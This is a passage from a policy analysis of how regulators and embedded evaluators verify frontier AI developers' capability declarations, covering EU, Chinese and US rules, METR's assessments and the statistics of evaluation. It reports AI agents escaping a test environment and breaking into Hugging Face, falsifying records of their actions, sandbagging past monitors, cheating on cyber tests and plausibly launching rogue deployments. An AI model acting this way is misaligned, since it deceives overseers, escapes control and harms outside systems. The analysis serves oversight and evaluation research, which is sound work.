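A company that breaches its duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can also require a company to fix a problem or withdraw a model. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market based on an initial finding that the company has broken the Act. This is the closest EU law comes to a power to stop a release. But the Model Report may not arrive until release day, so an evaluation prompted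 by a weak report would normally begin when customers already have the model.

The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026 and has so far mainly asked questions. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that, by the start of enforcement, the AI Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. By then, a panel of 60 independent experts had held its first meeting.

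The first information requests went out in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties, which according to Mondaq covered security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Mondaq also reports that a separate set of requests about copyright and training data went to more than 30 companies.

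In October the news site Arab 48 reported in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) that the Commission was reviewing replies on safety and security from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. Mondaq's more detailed account suggests that the number refers to the copyright requests, and that far fewer companies had to answer on safety.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their recent safety incidents. It asked how many had occurred, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices since, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions concern behaviour and safeguards more than declared levels. As far as is publicly known, by early December the Commission had neither begun an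 evaluation under Article 92 nor fined a model developer under the Act.

Four months is a short time for a regulator, and politics may explain some of the caution. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences after it fined Google €890 million under a different digital law. Campaigners think the early months are the wrong time for caution. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' safety practices, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

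### China's test before a public launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it launches a public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The measures do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

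The company first assesses itself or hires an outside firm to do it. It sends the regulator's provincial office the assessment report, its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data. Officials then put their own questions to the model, and the national regulator reviews the file before the service goes onto a public register.

China's cybersecurity standards committee put numbers on the self-assessment in February 2024, in a technical document called TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over in November 2025 with the same general method. The 2024 document asks a company to build three sets of questions:

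- at least 2,000 on 31 kinds of risky content, from which the company samples at least 1,000 and must get acceptable answers to at least 90%;
- at least 500 that the model should refuse, from which it samples at least 300 and must see refusals to at least 95%;
- at least 500 that the model should answer, from which it samples at least 300 and may see refusals to no more than 5%.

The third set stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. The 31 risks fall into five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialist fields such as medicine.

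Most Western safety frameworks lack measurable conditions like these, and a second tester could repeat the exercise. But the conditions measure what a model says with its safeguards on. A model that could write a working cyberattack might pass easily if it had learned to decline the request, so a pass is almost no evidence about capability. A 90% pass mark would also make little sense for weapons, where one complete and correct answer could be enough to do harm. And since the company writes its own question bank, it can make the bank easier than the questions real users will ask, although the officials' own test limits how much the company would gain by doing so.

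TC260-003 tells companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to the use of AI to write malicious software or make biological and chemical weapons. It sets no test questions or pass mark for any of these dangers. The government-backed *AI Safety Governance Framework* from September 2025 discusses weapons and loss of control at more length, but only as guidance.

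Some Chinese researchers would go further. A November 2026 World Internet Conference report, written by a group largely from Chinese institutions, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. The Cyberspace Administration already has a procedure it could use to make companies file the results before launch if it adopted that advice. The report says it represents no country's position.

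### South Korea and three American states

South Korea's AI Basic Act and the laws of California, New York and Illinois also make developers describe their risks, but they require less than EU law does and leave more of the checking to others.

| Law | What the developer must declare | To whom and when | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (in force January 2026) | How it identifies, assesses and reduces risks from very large models | The science ministry; no approval before release | The ministry, which can investigate and order corrections |
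| California, SB 53 (in force January 2026) | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model with a summary of its risk assessments | The public, by the time of release; regular summaries of risks from internal use to the state's emergency services office | The attorney general can sue; no routine audit |
| New York, RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | Broadly the same as California | The public, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | That office, with the attorney general able to sue |
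| Illinois, SB 315 (passed 2026) | A safety framework, including how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk | The public | An independent auditor whom the developer hires every year |

The South Korean duty applies to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is negligible for a frontier developer. California's main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalty there is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue, while EU fines can reach 3% of turnover.

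*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the Californian approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. Ziosi and her co-authors concede that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

Illinois law comes closest to filling that gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the law's requirement that large developers retain a third party each year for an independent audit. The auditor must check whether the developer complies with the law's section on safety frameworks. A company could pass by following an undemanding framework, and no clause quoted in the paper requires the auditor to determine whether a model is below a threshold.

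### When a complete file rests on weak tests

The Illinois audit points to the main objection to this approach. A file can contain every item on the regulator's list and still mislead, because the tests were too easy or the testers did not try hard enough. An official who reads that a model failed 40 hacking tasks can't tell from that number alone whether the model would have solved half of them with a better harness.

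A law that enforces a company's own promises can make this worse, because a company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that several measure their risks against those of competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards. They conclude that current frameworks work better as tools for a company's own improvement than as a basis for holding it to account.

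The EU's drafters foresaw part of the problem, so the Code requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to what a real attacker could do (Future of Life Institute, 2025, *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). A weak test could therefore breach the Code even if the company reported it honestly.

The random samples help officials notice some weak tests. If a technical fault spoiled half of the attempts in an evaluation, five random samples would include at least one spoiled attempt about 97% of the time. If the fault affected only one attempt in 20, five samples would reveal it just 23% of the time, but 100 samples would almost certainly do so. The AI Office therefore has a good reason to use its right to ask for more. However, samples cannot show what would have happened with a method that the company never tried.

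Another risk comes from the Code's exemption for models "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. If weak tests made the earlier model look safe, a new model could be wrongly judged safe by comparison and avoid outside evaluation.

Supporters of putting the burden of proof on developers answer that developers have strong reasons not to cheat. A false statement to the Commission can lead to a fine. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Hundreds of employees may know how a company tested a model, and the AI Office now has a tool they can use to report it. A company also has more reason to check a statement in a Model Report than one in a voluntary system card, which carries much less legal risk.

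This answer works well against lies and omissions, because a company that ran a demanding test and left an alarming result out of the file would be taking a serious risk. It works less well against honest error. "We found no evidence that the model can do this" is true even if the search was poor, and California exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Penalties for omission may also give a company a reason not to run its hardest test, since it would then have no result to disclose. The EU's elicitation rule should prevent that, but only if officials know enough to recognise when a company has fallen behind the state of the art.

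They can learn that only by doing some testing themselves or hiring people who do it. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter called in 2025 for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, and pointed out that UK AISI had recruited leading experts although it has no regulation to enforce. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November 2026, three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the EU's most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations where necessary.

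How well fines deter developers depends on that capacity too. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that anyone will discover a weak test, the expected fine is €3 million, which may well be less than it would lose by delaying a release to test properly.

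## The view that checking requires access inside the company

A regulator who suspects that a developer's tests of a model were flawed needs to see how they were run, and most of that record is on the developer's own systems. Supporters of a third view conclude that independent evaluators have to work inside the company, where they can read its logs, question its staff and use models available only to employees.

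Most outside evaluators have so far worked through an *API*, an interface that lets a tester's software send questions to a model and receive its answers. Charnock and colleagues, who argue for embedded assessment, point out that such tests reveal little about the company's internal systems and practices. A tester can use an API to show that a model can do something dangerous. It is much harder to show that the model can't, because the tester lacks four kinds of evidence:

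- Training records show whether the developer trained the model on questions like those in the test, and what it changed before release.
- Logs of internal tests show how many attempts the developer made, which ones it discarded and why the model failed. In a summary, a software crash can look the same as a real failure.
- Unreleased checkpoints may be more capable than the version the tester received.
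- Employees know which results worried them and which tests they thought were too easy.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, on interviews with employees: "they tell you what you're missing".

Models may also be able to hide what they can do. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests when prompted to, without being caught by monitors designed to detect this. That doesn't show that Astra underperforms unprompted. But a tester who sees only a low score can't tell whether a model lacks the ability or is holding back. An evaluator inside the company could compare the score with the model's daily work for employees.

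### Frontier AI auditing and its four levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues made the most detailed version of this argument in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). They define frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need "deep, secure access to non-public information". They base this on financial auditing, in which an outsider reads confidential accounts and publishes a conclusion that investors can use without seeing the accounts.

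The auditors would examine the company as a whole, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. An auditor checking a declared capability level could therefore ask who decided that a model was below a threshold and what evidence they had at the time. Some audits might also require access to the model's internal calculations, its training process and records of how the company uses its computers, as well as interviews with staff.

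Because audits differ in depth, the authors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the audit can support | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly claims about a particular system | Yes; the best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
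| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Claims about risk across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems and processes | Claims about company-wide risk, with greater confidence | No |
| AAL-4 | The deepest access and the fewest assumptions | A finding that the company did not deceive the auditor in any way that matters | No |

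An AAL-1 auditor could confirm that a company's test records support its declaration, provided the records are honest and complete. An AAL-2 auditor would have more ways to notice a gap but could still miss a determined effort to deceive. Ruling out deception by the developer would require AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues say will not be possible without more research.

An accurate audit may also become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models. Under this proposal, auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions no longer apply. Periodic deep reviews would continue, with extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents and automated monitoring in between.

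Several of the authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of assessment and would benefit from more demand for it. They also know from experience what companies withhold.

### The first two embedded assessments

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR staff member, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. He found several previously unknown weaknesses. Rein was testing safeguards, so his results provide little evidence about whether Anthropic had declared the right capability level. METR's account also doesn't mention checking whether staff respond to alarms quickly enough.

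The second took place at OpenAI after the company's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated how the agents had behaved. OpenAI gave them two days on site, then invited them back for four more.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity and 1.2 million message board entries, but they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Because there was so much to read, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which cost about $400,000 in API credits. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators wrote that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human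 researchers".

About 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. The agents had also learned to falsify the record of their actions, which affected roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed. Evaluators who verify a declaration from internal logs can therefore be reading an incomplete or false record even with employee-like access, so they would need to rerun at least some of the tests.

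### An investigation that did check a declaration

METR came much closer to checking a declared level in a longer investigation at Anthropic. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", the point at which its threshold for AI-assisted research applies. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores and data on training, and interviewing the people who build the models.

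METR could also read a confidential version of the Risk Report. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in this version than in the public one. The company's central estimate was just below two, and it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, five days before Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that it had met the threshold.

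An outside tester with an API could not have found the discrepancy between the two versions of the report. This is good evidence for the third view, although METR concluded only that a crossing was "plausible". Even with internal data and 11 weeks, the evaluators could not say for certain whether the company had crossed the line.

### Which claims inside access would settle

With access inside the company, evaluators could largely verify a benchmark score. They could read the full log, repeat the test with the company's own harness and see whether the company had reported its best run out of many. They could also compare the saved versions of the model and look for any training in between to determine whether the model tested is the model released.

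Checking a claim that a model has reached a threshold usually doesn't require access inside the company, because a demonstration is enough. The main exception is a threshold that concerns the company itself, such as how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Inside access would also help with weaker declarations, such as OpenAI's statement that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra. An embedded evaluator could have read the results behind that statement and judged how close they came to demonstrating that ability.

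Inside access is probably most valuable for checking a claim that a model has *not* reached a threshold, but it wouldn't settle that claim. Evaluators could see how hard the company had tried to elicit the capability, use its best tools, train the model further on the dangerous task and ask staff whether another method had worked better. If the model still failed, that would support the declaration much more strongly than an API test could. But someone might find a better method a month later, and how much repeated failures prove depends partly on statistics. Evaluators without security clearances might also not know which steps to test for biological weapons, so they would still need help from a government.

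With access inside the company, evaluators could check whether the safeguard filters are running, who can switch them off and how quickly staff respond to an alarm. They would still have to attack the public product to find out whether the filters work. Whether the safeguards are sufficient depends on how much risk is acceptable, which evaluators can't learn from the company's records.

### Models that only employees use

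A test before public release comes too late for a model that employees have been using for months, and it never happens for a model the company doesn't release. METR learned of three recent unreleased Anthropic models, whose training ended between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

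That estimate deserves caution, since METR itself has doubts about such surveys. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

The benchmark scores behind METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 are better evidence. Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that the acceleration shows up only when the internal models are included. Government testers who saw every public release but nothing else could have missed it.

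A model can also do harm without a public release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Earlier that year, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people's knowledge.

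The law covers internal use only loosely. California requires regular summaries of the risks, and the EU's Code of Practice requires a description of how a company uses its model to develop or evaluate others. Neither specifies which facts about internal models a developer must disclose, as Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out. They want developers to report:

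- how an internal model relates to the public ones, and where its abilities differ;
- its scores on tests of AI research skills, after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first;
- how long it works without human direction;
- how much of its developer's training pipeline a human expert reviews when changes are made.

The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted third parties would get the sensitive details. A government would learn from these reports which unreleased models to ask about. But the reports would still be the developer's own statements, and the two versions of Anthropic's August report show how much can depend on which version the reader gets.

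### What Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed so far

In September 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" too. The heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. On 15 October, Anthropic announced a more independent arrangement with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

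METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. The company may request the removal of only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe what it removed and say whether it considers the removal justified. Anthropic places tighter limits on other evaluators. Those at the lowest of its three tiers, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

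OpenAI took until 16 November to announce its programme, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations.

| Assessor | Subject | Time and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves the staff they may speak to |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
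| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | One training run; a wider review of monitoring still awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer study planned for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |

These are useful subjects, but none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI placed a model at the right level in cybersecurity or biology. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi adds that none will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. He welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but thinks it clearly falls short of Altman's promise.

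Much of the criticism concerns what staff know, which is the evidence outside testers lack most. Von Arx told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

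Three safety researchers also regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. They had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI had recently dismissed them. thezvi reports that OpenAI said it dismissed them over information shared during safety work with outsiders. Fair or not, the dismissals could make other employees reluctant to speak to assessors. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded assessment yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

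OpenAI has also linked the programme to the White House accord, which requires it to hire an outside auditor. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company describing this commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls", which is a narrower promise than employee-like access.

### Trade secrets, independence, cost and authority

Companies worry that evaluators working in their offices will learn valuable secrets, perhaps by overhearing a conversation. Charnock and colleagues reply that work on site can be safer than remote testing, because the company doesn't have to send credentials for its most sensitive systems over the internet. The company can also supply the computers, screen the evaluators and make them wait before joining a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from banks they supervised,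 while an AI company's own employees may be able to move to a competitor at once.

That reply addresses leaks better than it addresses publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration could help others go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported. He may be right, but the redactions leave the public to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. A government body that could read the unredacted version would reduce the problem.

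Evaluators may also depend on the company they assess. Anthropic pays Accenture for its work, and the two already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, but it accepts free access and model use from developers. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's permission to return the next year, which may give it a reason to be lenient.

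Brundage and colleagues propose requiring evaluators to disclose financial ties and use standard contracts, so that a company couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want a body, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Accreditation would help guard against incompetent or compromised auditors, but a competent, honest auditor could still receive too little access.

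The financial cost is small for a frontier developer. Even the $400,000 spent on AI analysis at OpenAI is minor compared with the "great cost and delays" that the company attributed to the Hugging Face incident. Qualified people are scarcer, and an organisation that sends six of them to one company has fewer left for tests before release. Standard contracts and a company employee assigned to help would save the evaluators some time.

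Private evaluators have no state authority, so they can't demand a document or delay a release, and a company can refuse to renew their access. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious concerns to the company's board first, and to a government body if the board fails to act. The auditors who conduct the annual audits that Illinois will require won't be regulators either.

State authority can also discourage companies from giving access voluntarily. A court can order a company to hand over an outside expert's findings, as a US federal court did when it made the bank Capital One produce a consultant's report on its data breach. The risk is real for AI companies, since California sued OpenAI in November over safety incidents. A company that lets evaluators in may create evidence that others can later use against it, while a competitor that keeps them out avoids that risk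 unless the law requires both to take part.

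## What a test result proves about a declared level

The three views differ over who should test a model and with what access, but under all of them a success is much stronger evidence than a failure. If a model breaks into a simulated network once, and the tester confirms that the break-in was genuine, then the model can do it, even if later attempts fail. If it never gets in, the tester knows only that the model failed with this method and this much effort. To prove that the model can't do it, the tester would have to rule out every prompt, tool and budget that anyone might try.

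A success must be sound to count as evidence of a capability level. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that UK AISI checked five models for cheating on cyber tasks and found it in all five. A model that exploits a fault in the test has shown some skill, but perhaps not the one the threshold describes, so testers need to read the log of a successful run before they count it. Even a sound success may not meet the full definition of a level. OpenAI's Critical level covers attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems, so a break-in at one network is only part of the evidence for it.

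When a test doesn't find an ability, the result is still some evidence that the model lacks it. That evidence is stronger the more likely the test was to find the ability if the model had it. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If the test would detect the ability nine times in ten when it is present, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 2%. If the test would detect it only three times in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 15%, which should change few decisions.

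### What tests can settle for each kind of claim

Developers' declarations contain five kinds of claim, and the difference between success and failure affects each of them differently.

| Claim | A check can confirm | A check can refute | A check cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | That the model gets this score with the stated harness and budget | The score, if repeat runs in the same setup differ by more than chance | Whether the score amounts to a threshold |
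| Threshold reached | The ability, through sound success on tasks that match the definition | Almost nothing; repeated failure only raises doubt | "Cannot rule out", which doesn't assert the ability |
| Threshold not reached | Only that the model failed under the stated conditions | The claim, through sound success on tasks that match the definition | Whether more effort would have succeeded |
| Safeguards sufficient | That the safeguards resisted the attacks tried | A claim that they block certain requests, through one working bypass | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
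| Tested model is the released model | That the model files are identical | That they are identical | Whether the filters, tools and instructions around the model are the same |

The most dangerous error is declaring that a model has not reached a capability level when it has, because the developer may then release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. Tests can expose that error, which is the best argument for government testing. But a government that doesn't find the capability has not confirmed the declaration, and a developer who announces that its model "passed" a government test is claiming too much.

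### How much a series of failures excludes

Models do not act the same way each time, so testers repeat a task. If a model's true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that it fails all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a rate of 5% and 59 runs, this is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. A tester who sees 59 failures in 59 runs can therefore exclude a true rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence. Excluding a rate of 1% or more takes 299 runs, all failures. UK AISI's published scores on its harder hacking puzzles are based on an average of five runs, and five failures in five runs exclude only rates above 45%.

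Those 59 failures are evidence only about the task, harness, budget and checkpoint used in the test. If the harness stops the model too early, all 59 runs share that fault, and a thousand more runs would not reveal it. The failures also provide little evidence about a different network.

A success rate below 5% can still matter. A model that succeeds 4% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. UK AISI's narrower hacking tasks cost about $10 per run on average, even with a large budget. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, divides the cost of all attempts by the number of successes to get a *cost per success*, which would be $250 at a 4% success rate and $10 per run. A real attacker may not get 100 attempts, though, since a failed one can alert the defenders.

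Ten runs of a test do little to distinguish the capabilities of two versions of a model, as results from UK AISI's best-known attack simulation show. In The Last Ones, a model starts with access to a simulated company network and must take it over in 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. UK AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. It later reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a later checkpoint finished in 6 of 10.

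The later checkpoint scored twice as high as the early one, but the 95% Wilson intervals (a standard estimate of a rate's plausible range) overlap widely, at about 11–60% for the early checkpoint and 31–83% for the later one. If both had the same true rate of about 45%, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about a quarter of such comparisons. A tester would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%.

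Other results make it more likely that the improvement was real. The later checkpoint finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 runs, while the early one never finished it. UK AISI had warned against concluding much from the early checkpoint's failure, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the industrial part.

Counting completed steps also gives more information about each run than recording only a pass or fail. The early checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time.

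If a threshold depends only on whether a model can do something at all, 3 successes in 10 runs meet it just as 6 do. UK AISI concluded from the early checkpoint alone that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. The difference between 3 and 6 matters only if the threshold requires a certain reliability, which ten runs can hardly measure. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of simulated networks, found that results varied greatly from run to run.

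### Why short access and small budgets lower the result

Good elicitation takes several rounds. The tester connects the model to tools, writes instructions, sets a budget and has the model attempt the tasks. The tester then reads the logs to see why attempts failed. The model may have lacked a skill, but it may also have lost track of its earlier work, or a tool may have returned errors. The tester fixes what they can and tries again. Further training on similar tasks can improve results more, but it needs deeper access to the model and often takes longer than everything else.

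Short access limits how many times testers can try a setup, diagnose its failures and change it. On Zero Energy, UK AISI's newest simulated network, the median run by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A team with one week of access could do many such runs in parallel but complete at most three rounds of changes. Its result would probably be too low, especially for abilities that take longest to bring out.

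A limit on computing power has the same effect. Testers usually set it in *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would need. A task that would take the human a minute takes the model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week-long task takes billions. A fixed limit therefore rules out the longest and hardest tasks first.

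No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded only failures, even from a model that finishes three runs in ten with 100 million. Fifty-nine such failures would have ruled out a 5% success rate at 10 million tokens, but the tester would have missed the model's ability to finish with more.

Until late 2025, larger token budgets made less difference because many models soon got stuck. But UK AISI and Irregular found that models released in November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget, according to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

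UK AISI warned that a model with a 5% success rate on a budget of 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold. A tester who made ten attempts with the smaller budget would see no successes about 60% of the time. With the larger budget, that chance would fall to 3%.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tried larger budgets in other subjects. They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 more tokens, and let them submit answers more than once and summarise earlier work to free up memory. The table combines their averages with UK AISI's cyber estimate. A model's *time horizon* is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time.

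| Test | Smaller budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI cyber tasks, best models | 2.5 million | 50 million | Time horizon from about 2 hours to 14 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 percentage points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 percentage points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 percentage points |
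| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 points |

Extra computing power doesn't help on every test. The usual budget for SWE-Bench Pro was already large, and on HealthBench every model stopped improving early. The gains in mathematics varied widely between models and were measured on only 12 problems. UK AISI suggests that computing power helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. This makes low budgets a particular problem for hacking tests. Low budgets may matter less in biology, where a model can't check by itself whether cells in a dish have survived.

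In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a rise from 2 hours to 14 hours would take about 13 months, so two honest testers with different budgets could disagree about the same model by about a year's progress.

Simple changes in method also affect scores. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting a model keep submitting answers raised its score by between 6 and 17 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right and 9 points when it didn't. Such feedback is reasonable in hacking tests, because an attacker usually learns at once whether an exploit has worked, but it could make other tests too easy.

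### Models that recognise a test

Models may recognise that they are in a test and perform differently. If a model does worse for this reason, a "not reached" finding may reflect its behaviour during testing more than its ability. More runs would not fix this, since the model could recognise every one. The 95% confidence from 59 failures accounts only for random variation, so a tester should never present it as the probability that a model lacks an ability.

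A model cannot succeed at a task by holding back, so a valid success still shows that it has the capability. But a model that behaves more carefully when tested could make its safeguards look stronger than they are. Testers can make tests more realistic, compare scores with the model's ordinary work, or train the model further on the task. These steps make a failure more informative, but none of them proves that the model did its best.

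### From a test score to real-world danger

Thresholds usually describe real-world harm, such as help with a weapon or an attack on a defended system. A test replaces the real situation with a safe, repeatable one, which can be easier or harder.

Zero Energy is the most realistic network that UK AISI has described. A security company helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, helped review the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted route to the goal. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are more informative than most because the other models' successes show that the range was solvable.

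The network was still easier than a well-run company's in several ways:

- No people or AI systems watched for intruders, although automated protection was running on the machines.
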